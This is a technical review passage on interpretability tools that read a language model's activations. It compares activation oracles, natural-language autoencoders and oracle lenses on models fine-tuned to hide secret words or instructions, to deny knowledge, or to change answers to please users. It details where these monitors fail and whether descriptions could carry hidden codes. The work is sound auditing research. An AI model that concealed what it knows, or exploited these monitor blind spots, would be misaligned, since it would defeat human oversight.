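Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide something, or that had developed an unwanted behavior through fine-tuning. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

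In the Taboo task, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In a second task, the model follows an extra, encoded instruction and keeps it secret. The oracle scored 59% on this task, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. It also beat the earlier internal methods on a third task, in which the model has learned the user's gender and denies knowing it. On two of these three tasks, the oracle beat the best prompting-only method, which has the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is".

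The fourth task used models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models on an unrelated prompt. An auditing agent read the oracle's answers and guessed the topic of the fine-tuning. The guesses averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as with the Activation Difference Lens, a method that combines Patchscopes with steering. Getting the topic right earned a 2, and higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved normally outside their topic, so 2 may have been close to the highest achievable score.

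These are good results for a method that needs no adjustment for each task, but the questions contained strong hints. For Taboo, the researchers asked "What is the secret word in this text?" An auditor who didn't know there was a secret word would not have asked this. The fourth task avoids the problem because its question was only "Can you describe what is happening in this text?"

### Text inversion

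An oracle can answer correctly without extracting any information about what the model has computed. An activation carries a lot of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle can recover that text and answer from it, as any reader of the text could. This is called text inversion. Training encourages it because most of the examples reward predicting nearby tokens.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues found that a language model given only the input text did as well as or better than methods that read activations on several common tests. High scores on those tests therefore can't show that a method has found anything beyond the text. The researchers also trained a separate model to recover the input from the activations, so they could compare answers based on the recovered text with answers read directly from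 the activations.

One proposed test uses questions whose answers aren't in the prompt. Researchers fine-tune a model on facts about fictional people, such as Maria Silva's favorite food, then give it a prompt that contains only a name. Recovering "My name is Maria Silva" doesn't reveal what she eats. LatentQA models did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test, accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training set, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So these oracles recover some information that isn't in the text, but they miss most of it. The fine-tuned models may account for part of the shortfall, since they answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance when the same facts were put as yes-or-no questions.

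### Failures of the released oracles

The conference paper *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the public oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks closer to real safety work. Many answers were too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers asked for more detail, the oracles gave confident but made-up answers. In an earlier write-up, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a judge model rated about half of 77 answers about reasoning problems as vague or generic.

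Three of their tasks rule out text inversion, and the oracles were at or near chance on all of them. In one, the target model had processed an arithmetic problem but not yet written the answer. The oracle kept proposing the same few numbers, including 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369. Another task used puzzles, some with a key fact missing. The researchers found 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that the model had written for both complete and incomplete puzzles. Only the preceding context differed, so an oracle that read the activations should have responded differently. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases.

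The third task was to detect when a model had changed its answer to please the user without mentioning this in its reasoning. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the oracle got 0.60 at best. This figure is imprecise because there were only 20 prompts.

The oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to backtrack. About 10% of their answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed those a language model could have given from the preceding text. The researchers then edited earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack at the same tokens for a different reason. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its answer, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

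Jakkli and colleagues point out a second confound. An oracle is a capable language model, so it may answer from what it learned in training rather than from the activations. When they asked about topics that Chinese models censor, an oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. They therefore recommend also running every evaluation without activations. This check and text-inversion controls catch different errors, since an oracle that learned nothing about a topic in training might still recover the input text from the activations.

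Some results were positive. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to the model's activations, the oracle detected a change before the model's text showed any. It also chose the right reason for backtracking from four options in 66% of 15 cases, compared with 47% for a language model given only the few tokens at that point. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that the negative results come from the training rather than the general approach.

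### Better training and AObench

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) acted on this diagnosis. Nanda worked on both projects, and Karvonen joined the second. The most effective change was a new set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a target model's reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second. The answer should be hard to guess from the text of the first part but plausibly present in its activations. The oracle gets only those activations, so recovering the text should not be enough to answer the question.

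They also replaced web text with the target model's own reasoning in the text-prediction task, supplied activations from five neighboring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength at which activations enter the oracle. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of tests that includes several of Jakkli and colleagues' tasks. They adjusted its scores for chance, so guessing gets about zero.

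| Training | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original method | 0.244 |
| Original with the new text-prediction data only | 0.274 |
| Original with the new questions only | 0.310 |
| All changes | 0.435 |

The overall gain of 0.19 is sizable, but Bauer and colleagues describe the improvement in capability as marginal and the oracles as much more pleasant to use. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. The new questions at first led the oracles to invent more, probably because specific answers are easier to get wrong. The later changes raised the score for avoiding invention from 68.8% to 84.6%.

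Some of the earlier failures may have come from how researchers used the oracles. On the backtracking task, the original oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which beat a model reading the full text. Bauer and colleagues also argue that a tendency to answer "No" makes oracles look worse than they are. On a test for answers that please the user, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time but had an AUC of 0.83, because it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, even if "No" was still more likely. That tendency can't explain the poor result in Jakkli and colleagues' version of the task, because their 0.60 was already an AUC.

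Text inversion remains a concern. In an early run, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same task but gave it the preceding text instead of activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence, but they accept that if the result held on every task, oracles would be no better for monitoring than a model that reads the text. Oracles could still show what a particular activation contains. The oracles they trained for narrow tasks matched linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, but never clearly beat them.

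*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a newer recipe, in which an oracle trained on Qwen3.6-27B receives activations from every layer of the target model, each at the matching layer of the oracle. But 37.5% of the oracle's training data is still context prediction on ordinary web text, so it keeps some of the old incentive to recover text.

### Turning a verbalizer into an oracle

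An NLA's verbalizer has already learned to write about activations, so it might be a good starting point for an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They fine-tuned four checkpoints from the verbalizer's training on the LatentQA questions, along with a plain copy of Opus 4.6 for comparison. They also made a third group of oracles with PastLens, a simpler preparation in which a model receives an activation and learns to reproduce up to 50 tokens that came before it.

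Every oracle made from a verbalizer beat the one made from the plain copy. But more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and the verbalizer from right after the warm start sometimes produced a better oracle than later versions did. The benefit may therefore come largely from training to write about activations rather than from learning to reconstruct them.

PastLens often performed about as well as the NLA and required less computation, so the researchers don't currently recommend the NLA as a route to a strong oracle. But PastLens oracles trained on two or three million sequences showed a rare, directly visible case of text inversion. On one test, they ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text, even after being fine-tuned to answer questions.

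Simple changes to the wording of a question also shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. For a test on deliberately poor answers, one version of the question was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and another asked whether the assistant had answered that way out of ethical concern. The second version supplies a motive that the oracle only has to confirm. If two oracles differ by less than this shift, the difference means little unless it holds across several wordings.

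### Prompted and unprompted readings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. Their example is a version of Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian to an English message. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, although the verbalizer's prompt did not. Nobody would have thought to ask an oracle at that stage whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, and if someone had, a "yes" could have been a guess based on the question.

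The argument for asking direct questions is that a description has limited space and may leave out the one fact an auditor needs. An example with invented numbers shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose there is initially an even chance that an activation represents the user as Russian.

| Reading | Probability if represented | Probability if not | Updated probability that it is represented |
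|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle answers "yes" | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Oracle answers "no" | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Description mentions Russian | 30% | 1% | 97% |
| Description doesn't mention Russian | 70% | 99% | 41% |

A spontaneous mention in a description is much stronger evidence that something is present than a "yes" from the oracle. But a "no" from the oracle is moderately informative, whereas an omission from the description is only weak evidence of absence. The unprompted method is therefore better for discovering something unexpected, and the direct question for checking whether a particular thing is absent.

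The advantage of a spontaneous mention depends on false mentions being rare, and reading more descriptions makes it more likely that at least one contains a false mention. If each description independently has a 1% chance of mentioning Russian for no reason, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of 50 will. Some words also come up regardless of the activation. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used NLAs to look for the secret words of 20 Taboo models. The word "book" appeared often in the descriptions for all of them, so its appearance was weak evidence even for the model whose secret was "book".

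The same researchers found a clear case of a summary burying the important fact. They compared methods on three models fine-tuned on harmful advice, with scores from 1 to 5:

| Fine-tuned on | Activation oracle | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.73 | 2.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| Extreme sports | 2.80 | 2.27 |
| Mean | 3.18 | 2.67 |

The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text and mentioned the fine-tuning topic only in passing, if at all. The agent that read them mistook the recurring genre labels for the main finding. Even so, the oracle's higher average comes entirely from the financial model, and the NLA averaged slightly higher on the other two models. The Activation Difference Lens outscored both methods, with a mean of 3.55.

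An oracle can also give a reading without a leading question if the request is general enough. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) gave an oracle one generic request and had a judge model use its answer to pick the true account of a conversation from among similar false ones. The oracle's answers closed 19% of the gap between the judge's score with mismatched evidence and a perfect score. NLA descriptions closed 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, so neither method had a clear advantage. Both did far worse than giving the judge the conversation itself, which closed at least 92%.

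Another of Denamganaï's experiments shows how much a general description can omit. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions after a hint, which sometimes changed its answer. A linear probe on the activation just before the answer partly predicted whether the hint had changed it, with an AUC of about 0.7. None of the 465 NLA descriptions at that position mentioned a hint. The oracle's answers helped little either, but it received only the generic request, so the experiment doesn't show whether a direct question about the hint would have worked.

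Several precautions can make a direct question less leading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then repeats the question with the options reversed and averages the results, which cancels any preference for the last option. The study also compares the probabilities of the answers instead of relying on the word the oracle writes.

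Repeated sampling helps too. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time with one activation. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Asking the oracle how sure it is works much less well. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the confidence an oracle states in words barely predicts whether its answer is right. Agreement between samples doesn't guarantee a right answer either, because an oracle that answers 10 or 12 to every arithmetic problem could give the same wrong answer every time.

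An oracle's "no" needs checking as much as its "yes". *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Before trusting a "no", one should therefore ask the same question about activations where the answer is known to be "yes". This test is also needed when using an oracle to check an NLA's description. The oracle and the NLA usually both start as copies of the target model, so they may share its assumptions about which answers are plausible. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods.

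## How the reconstruction errors compare

Anthropic has published reconstruction errors for the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), the oracle lens and the J-space decomposition. This measure doesn't apply to activation oracles.

| Instrument | Model | Layer | Text | Description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLA | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | two-thirds of the way up | mostly general documents | up to 500 tokens of prose | FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, with vectors rescaled to length one |
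| Oracle lens | Claude Haiku 4.5 | about two-thirds of the way up | Assistant turns | ten weighted phrases of four tokens | 31% of whitened variance |
| J-space | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | five layers in the middle range | not given with the figure | about 25 weighted tokens | never above 10% of variance, beyond what random directions explain |
| Template lens | – | – | – | scores for a fixed list of words | no figure |

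The NLA figures come from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and the others come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On open models, NLAs score about the same with much shorter descriptions (0.71 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.752 for Qwen2.5-7B). The public oracle lenses for Qwen3.6-27B score lower than Anthropic's, explaining 15% to 19% of whitened variance with eight phrases.

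The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the methods. Gurnee and colleagues write that the oracle lens has "considerably lower reconstruction accuracy" than NLAs, and they may be right, but the published figures can't be used to confirm it. Haiku 4.5 is the only model in the table with both an NLA and an oracle lens, applied at about the same depth. Even for that model, the two figures are based on different kinds of variance, different text, descriptions of very different lengths and different rules for turning words into a vector.

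Nobody seems to have published a reconstruction error for the template lens. Gong and colleagues and the replication in *Template lens* scored it on whether it finds the right word. The method doesn't produce a reconstruction by default, because it scores each word separately and never adds the templates up. One could measure the error by fitting a weighted sum of templates to each activation. The public templates in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* would allow this for Qwen3.6-27B.

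The J-space figure is the only one in the table corrected for chance. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the share that a "same-size" set of random directions explains, and the size of this correction depends on what "same-size" means. If the set has 25 directions, it would explain less than 1% of an activation in a model with 5,120 dimensions. If the set is as large as the vocabulary, with about 250,000 directions, some will lie fairly close to any given activation by chance, and the best 25 will together explain roughly 7% to 8%. In that case, the uncorrected J-space share could be as high as 17% or 18%.

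### Raw and whitened variance

An example with invented numbers shows how much whitening can change a score. Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated directions. Five have a variance of 14 each, and the other 95 have about 0.32 each. The total is 100, so each direction's variance is also its percentage of the total. After whitening, each direction accounts for 1% of the total variance.

| Directions recovered perfectly | Raw variance explained | Whitened variance explained |
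|---|---|---|
| The 5 large ones | 70% | 5% |
| 31 small ones | 9.8% | 31% |
| The 5 large ones and 26 small ones | 78% | 31% |
| 3 large ones and all 95 small ones | 72% | 98% |

In the first two rows, the instrument that recovers only the five large directions looks seven times as good as the other on raw variance but six times worse on whitened variance. The second row also happens to match two of Anthropic's figures, so one paper could report a reconstruction as "under 10%" and another could report the same reconstruction as "31%".

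In this example, a whitened figure of 31% is compatible with any raw figure from 10% to 78%. That range covers nearly all of the 60% to 80% that the Claude NLAs reach. Real activations have a different spread of variances, so the limits would be different, but converting between the two figures would still require the variance and reconstruction error in each direction, not just the averages.

The choice of measure also affects what an instrument learns to describe. In the example, an NLA trained on raw error gains 14 points for conveying one of the large directions but only 0.32 for conveying a small one. An oracle rewarded in whitened space, like the one in *Oracle Lens (AO)*, gains the same amount for either. If the concept an auditor cares about lies in a small direction, an NLA trained on raw error gets little reward for describing it.

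Some results from Bazzani and Mossing would fit this explanation. They tested whether their NLAs could name the technique behind a model's answer to a math problem and the period in which a book was written. Scores on both tests rose early in training and then fell, even though the reconstruction reward kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace useful information with information that improves reconstruction more. They didn't measure whether the lost information lay in low-variance directions, so that part of the explanation is a guess.

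Whitening prevents the oracle lens from scoring well by adjusting weights alone. The lens fits the weights of its phrases using the original activation, whereas an NLA's reconstructor receives only text. With raw variance, this could be a large advantage. In the example, someone could list the same five directions for every activation and still explain 70% of the variance by adjusting the weights, provided they can be negative. In whitened space, any fixed list of ten directions explains on average at most ten divided by the number of dimensions, which is 0.2% for a model with 5,120. Nearly all of the oracle lens's 31% must therefore come from choosing phrases that suit the particular activation.

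Neither measure is the correct one. Raw variance can depend mostly on a few outlier dimensions. Whitened variance includes so many possibly noisy directions that even an excellent description might never explain close to 100% of it.

### From cosine to variance explained

Some researchers report the cosine between an activation and its reconstruction instead of the FVE. If both vectors have length one, there is a simple relation between the two. The squared error is

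$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2+\lVert\hat h\rVert^2-2\,h\cdot\hat h=2(1-\cos)$$

The FVE divides the average error by the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$. Since each activation has length one, that error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h\rVert^2-\lVert\bar h\rVert^2=1-\lVert\bar h\rVert^2$$

so that, with $\cos$ now standing for the average cosine,

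$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{2(1-\cos)}{1-\lVert\bar h\rVert^2}$$

The squared length of the mean, $\lVert\bar h\rVert^2$, equals the average cosine between two activations picked independently at random. It is zero if these pairs are perpendicular on average, and close to one if all activations point in nearly the same direction.

| Squared length of the mean | Cosine needed for an FVE of 0.7 | FVE for a cosine of 0.8 |
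|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | −1.00 |

A cosine of 0.8 can therefore be a respectable result or no better than guessing. Chalnev's cycle-consistent activation oracles reached about 0.8 on Qwen3-8B, but comparing this with an NLA's FVE requires knowing the length of the mean activation. Chalnev also found that most reconstructions were closest to their own activation out of 1,000. This is better evidence that the descriptions carried specific information, because a component common to all activations can't help with that test.

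Unlike an NLA, the oracle lens fits the length of the reconstruction as well as its direction, because its weights can take any non-negative value. With the best length, the share explained is the square of the cosine, so a score of 31% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.56 in whitened space. If both vectors had to have length one, as they do for NLAs, and the mean were zero, the same cosine would give an FVE of only 0.11. For good reconstructions, the two scores are nearly equal. At a cosine of 0.85, the free length gives 0.72 and the fixed length gives 0.70.

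The choice of text affects the FVE because the mean and the variance both depend on it. For example, an average error of 0.15 would give an FVE of 0.7 on a mixture of many kinds of text with a variance of 0.5. It would give an FVE of 0.5 on Assistant turns alone if their variance were 0.3, because they resemble each other more. The 31% for the oracle lens comes from Assistant turns in transcripts that the model wrote itself. About 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs resembles ordinary pretraining documents, and the rest comes from chats with earlier Claude models.

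Even two NLA scores are hard to compare if they come from different models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied the released NLA for Llama-3.3-70B to 20 versions of the model that each conceal a secret word. Compared with the original model, FVE fell by an average of 0.075 on neutral prompts and 0.309 on prompts about the secret. They used the same variance in the denominator throughout, so the whole drop comes from larger reconstruction errors. In the original open models, FVE rose with model size, but among the three Claude models, the largest, Opus 4.6, had the lowest FVE.

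### What 12 tokens of text can reconstruct

A high FVE could also come from copying, since a description that quotes the text may allow an excellent reconstruction without describing anything the model has computed. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation without explaining what the activation does.

Bazzani and Mossing measured how well activations can be reconstructed from copied text. They trained a version of the NLA on Qwen3-8B whose verbalizer receives the activations at 12 consecutive positions, while the reconstructor rebuilds only the last one. This NLA reached an FVE of about 0.8, but its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text word for word, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA that receives one position. They then trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12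 tokens of the text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on documents it had not been trained on.

This is less surprising because a copy of the target model's lower layers can use the last 12 tokens to repeat much of the target model's computation at that point, except for whatever depended on earlier text. A score of 0.64 therefore mostly reflects how much of an activation the nearest words determine.

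On Qwen3-8B, a dozen copied tokens are enough to reach the lower part of the 0.6 to 0.8 FVE range that the Claude NLAs score in. That is much higher than the 0.3 to 0.4 that NLAs typically score after the warm start, when their descriptions imitate Claude's summaries of the text. These scores come from different models, but the difference is large, so some of the FVE that reinforcement learning adds may come from learning to reproduce nearby wording.

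The 12-position NLA conveys more than its last 12 tokens. Raising the FVE from 0.64 to 0.8 cuts the unexplained share from 0.36 to 0.20, or by about 44%. The baseline doesn't show whether the extra information is the model's own conclusions or more of the text, such as the topic and format of earlier paragraphs. In these experiments, a description could have up to 150 tokens and the source text up to 300, so a description had room for at least half of the source. A better baseline would give the reconstructor as many tokens of source text as the description contains. If that baseline matched the NLA's score, the FVE would provide no evidence that the description had added anything to the text.

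Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that their NLAs can't simply copy their input, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. This rules out copying the whole text, but the 12-token baseline shows that an NLA wouldn't need to copy all of it. The researchers find that descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the context, though quotations don't dominate.

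These results don't show that NLA descriptions are mostly copied text. The ordinary NLA repeated only short runs of tokens, and Bazzani and Mossing give no 12-token comparison for it. Their 12-position version did better than the ordinary one at dating books and about as well on most other tests, so they don't consider its quoting a major problem at present. However, they trained only two copies of it. An FVE should be reported with the score of a reconstructor that receives only nearby text, because otherwise an FVE of 0.8 could be a large improvement over copying or hardly any.

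### A small part that controls what the model reports

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the oracle lens's figure may be lower because the lens extracts only what is in the model's "workspace", their term for the representations that a model can report on and use in flexible reasoning. NLAs are meant to reconstruct the entire activation. If their suggestion is right, much of the 69% that the oracle lens leaves unexplained is content that the model could not put into words.

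For this to be plausible, the reportable content must be a small part of what the model represents. Showing that this part is also important requires intervening on it. The researchers measured the part's size and intervened on it in an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. To get a vector for a concept such as soccer, they recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then looked for the weighted sum of 16 J-lens vectors, with non-negative weights, closest to this concept vector. This sum, called the J-space part, contained a median of 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

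These vectors were used in the swap experiment mentioned earlier, in which the model thinks of an item and names it. Swapping their J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainder succeeded in 5%. Swapping the two words' J-lens vectors instead succeeded in 88%.

The remainder's small effect also seems to pass through the J-space. Later layers could detect the concept in the remainder and write it back into the J-space. When the researchers blocked this route by holding the relevant J-space content at its original values, the remainder's success rate fell from 5% to zero.

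The researchers rescaled all the changes to the same length, which makes the contrast look larger than it would be at natural sizes. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, while the remainder has about 97% of it, so the rescaling greatly favors the J-space part. The 59% and 5% therefore compare effects per unit of length. But a related experiment largely answers this objection. When the researchers planted concepts in the model's activations and asked it what it had detected, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

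A second experiment gives a similar but less extreme result for reasoning. The researchers used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, and built a vector for each step by averaging activations from other prompts that imply it. The J-space part typically held 10% to 15% of this vector's variance. Swapping that part changed the model's answer as intended in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers blocked its route through the J-space. More of the concept's influence seems to start outside the J-space than in the first experiment, though most of it still passes through the J-space.

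A direction can vary little and still have a large effect if the layers above respond strongly to it. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the next layer's MLP amplifies a typical J-lens vector up to about ten times as strongly as a random direction, which helps explain why such a small part of the concept vector has so much influence. This influence is partly a result of the method, since the J-lens selects directions for their average effect on the model's output. But the method didn't guarantee that the rest of the concept vector would have so little effect, because the researchers obtained that vector without using the J-lens.

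The experiment shows that variance explained is a poor guide to importance, and this applies to NLAs too. An FVE of 0.8 leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, which is twice the largest J-space share. In principle, an NLA could score 0.8 and miss everything the model could report, although NLA descriptions do mention such content.

### Does the oracle lens recover only reportable content?

The concept-vector experiment makes the workspace interpretation plausible but doesn't test it, because the experiment divides concept vectors rather than whole activations and uses J-lens vectors rather than the oracle's phrases. Nobody has reported swapping the part of an activation that the oracle lens recovers and comparing the effect with that of swapping the part it misses.

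The division between the two instruments may also be less neat than this. The oracle lens turns a phrase into something close to the average activation before that phrase. This average includes whatever the contexts have in common, whether or not the model could report it. For instance, the activations before ", v in list(d.items()" will mostly come from Python loops, so the vector probably contains information about syntax and indentation. The oracle lens can recover some of this automatically tracked information just by naming likely upcoming text, which it does at most positions.

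An NLA also has to put everything into words, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information in an activation may be impossible to verbalize. An NLA might still convey some of it indirectly. If a description quotes the end of the text, the reconstructor can process those words and compute the grammatical details itself. This could account for part of the NLA's higher score, but it would not make the description more informative to a reader.

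At least four other explanations could account for a difference between the two instruments, if a fair comparison confirmed that there is one.

The oracle lens's list is 40 tokens, less than a tenth as long as a long NLA description. The evidence on how much shorter descriptions increase reconstruction error is mixed. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compressed finished descriptions to two or three sentences, the FVE fell substantially. But an NLA trained with a length penalty wrote descriptions about 40% shorter, and its FVE was only 0.015 lower. A model that learns to be brief may choose what to leave out much better than one that summarizes afterward. Neither experiment tested a 90% cut. The oracle lens also gets a numerical weight for each phrase, which an NLA would have to express in words.

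The oracle lens can only add its phrases' vectors. The NLA's reconstructor reads the description as a whole, so it can represent how one claim changes the meaning of another. Gong and colleagues point out that adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" gives the same result in either order. They also split 500 single-token words in two and averaged the J-lens vectors of the pieces. Depending on the model, this average was closest to the original word's vector for only 23% to 67% of the words. The problem of combining vectors is worst for the J-space, which has only single tokens. The oracle lens avoids it within a phrase but not between phrases.

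An NLA's reconstructor, unlike the oracle lens's frozen one, can adapt during training to its verbalizer's habits, including false statements used consistently. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes detecting this by scoring each explanation with both the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer and an independent one. If the score is much lower with the independent reconstructor, part of the FVE depends on conventions that the verbalizer and its own reconstructor developed together.

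Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that these conventions don't depend on exact wording. The FVE fell only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or reordered their points. But a shared convention about meaning would survive translation. If the pair used "restaurant review" to stand for cancelled trains, the French for "restaurant review" would work nearly as well.

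**The oracle may miss phrases that would fit better.** *Oracle Lens* provides good evidence for this. Its search for eight fitting phrases explained more than twice as much of the whitened variance as the single-layer oracles trained on the search results. The search also had to reconstruct activations as a sum of phrase vectors, so that requirement can't be the main obstacle. The comparison may somewhat favor the search, since it worked on the oracles' training activations.

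This is also the best evidence against treating 31% as the reportable share of Haiku 4.5's activations. If a search for better phrases raised the score, the reportable share would stay the same. Gurnee and colleagues don't give a comparable search result for Haiku, and their oracle was trained with reinforcement learning, so its shortfall may be smaller. The 31% is best treated as a lower limit on the whitened variance that ten phrases can explain with that reconstructor.

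### A comparison that would settle it

A fair comparison would use one model, one layer and the same held-out tokens, and report both raw and whitened variance for every instrument. The whitening would have to come from separate text. Each reconstruction should also have its length fitted in the same way, since a free length helps poor reconstructions. The different explanations would then predict different results:

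| Possible cause of a lower oracle-lens score | What to change | Result if this is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter description | Train an NLA with a limit of 40 tokens, and an oracle with more phrases | The scores come together |
| Adding up vectors | Train an unrestricted reconstructor on the oracle's phrases | The oracle lens's score rises toward the NLA's |
| Frozen reconstructor | Score the NLA's text with a reconstructor trained separately | The NLA's score falls |
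| Poor choices by the oracle | Search for better phrases with the same reconstructor | The oracle lens's score rises |
| Only reportable content | Make all these changes together | A difference remains, mostly in directions that have little effect on reports |

The changes may interact, so it would help to test them together as well as one at a time. Comparing each instrument with a baseline of the same number of tokens of source text would show how much it improves on copying.

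Anthropic has both an NLA and an oracle lens for Haiku 4.5 and could compare them directly. For outsiders, Qwen3.6-27B is the most convenient model. It has public J-lenses, templates and oracle lenses, and *oracle-lens-data* includes fitted whitening transformations and the conversations needed to recreate the activations. It has no NLA, however, and training one would take a lot of compute. A first step that requires no training would be to measure the whitened variance explained by one of the four released NLAs and see how much whitening changes its score.

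The last row of the table also requires testing what the recovered part does. Researchers could put each reconstruction back into the model and see which behaviors survive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have tried something like this with a poem. They took an NLA description of the activation just before the second line of a couplet, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, and replaced the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text. Haiku 3.5 then consistently rhymed with "mouse", provided that the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the plan for the rhyme. The same replacement didn't change what Opus 4.6 wrote. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that the plan is spread over several tokens, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean that the reconstruction lacked the plan.

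Line length would be a good test of the opposite kind, because models can use it without making it reportable. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width. The model continued them with line breaks in about the right places, but the J-lens showed almost no numbers, and changing the counts in the J-space did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the line width, the count appeared in the J-space, and changing it changed the answer. One could train a linear probe to predict line width from activations during the continuation task, then apply it to both kinds of reconstruction. If the workspace interpretation is right, the NLA's reconstructions should retain more of the count than the oracle lens's. If neither retains it, the NLA is also missing content that the model uses but doesn't put into words.

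## Whether the descriptions are true of the activation

A low reconstruction error shows that a trained model can rebuild the activation from a description, but not that a person would learn anything true from reading the description. For that, the words have to carry the information through their ordinary meaning, and the claims they make have to be correct.

Suppose an activation comes from a news item about a cancelled train. The reconstructor could recover it from garbled text if the verbalizer and the reconstructor had developed a code. It could also recover it well from a description that correctly mentions a cancelled train but includes a made-up station name, relying mostly on the description's ordinary meaning.

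Truth is also hard to check because researchers usually have to compare a description with the source text, which may not contain the same information as the activation. The model might represent Oslo's main station even though the news item never names it. A description that mentions the station would then be true of the activation without matching the text. Conversely, the verbalizer might correctly guess a detail of the text that the activation doesn't contain. Most published error rates measure how well descriptions agree with the text.

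### Tests for hidden codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the rewriting tests mentioned earlier to look for codes. Shuffling a description's points would destroy a code based on their order, and paraphrasing the text or translating it into French would destroy one based on particular words. None of these changes lowered FVE by much, and the drops did not grow over training.

Two other changes lowered it substantially: summarizing the description in two or three sentences, and rewriting the description to be coherent. Both changes remove information, so the researchers don't treat these losses as clear evidence of a code. The coherence rewrite, for example, deletes claims that contradict each other. At least one of two contradictory claims must be false, so this result may mean that false claims sometimes help the reconstructor. If a description places the same event at two universities,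 the reconstructor may get a stronger signal that the text is about a university.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a complementary test on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to reconstruction, but removing their content words made it much worse. Reconstruction therefore seems to depend on what the words mean rather than on punctuation or layout. Neither set of tests would detect a phrase that the two models consistently use to mean something other than its ordinary meaning.

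### Swapping in another reconstructor

A reconstructor that has never trained with the verbalizer can expose such a convention. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes this check in a toy setting, where small models process stories and marketplace scenes built from fixed templates. Each template has slots for details, so we know the correct value of every detail and whether the model has reached it by the position the activation comes from.

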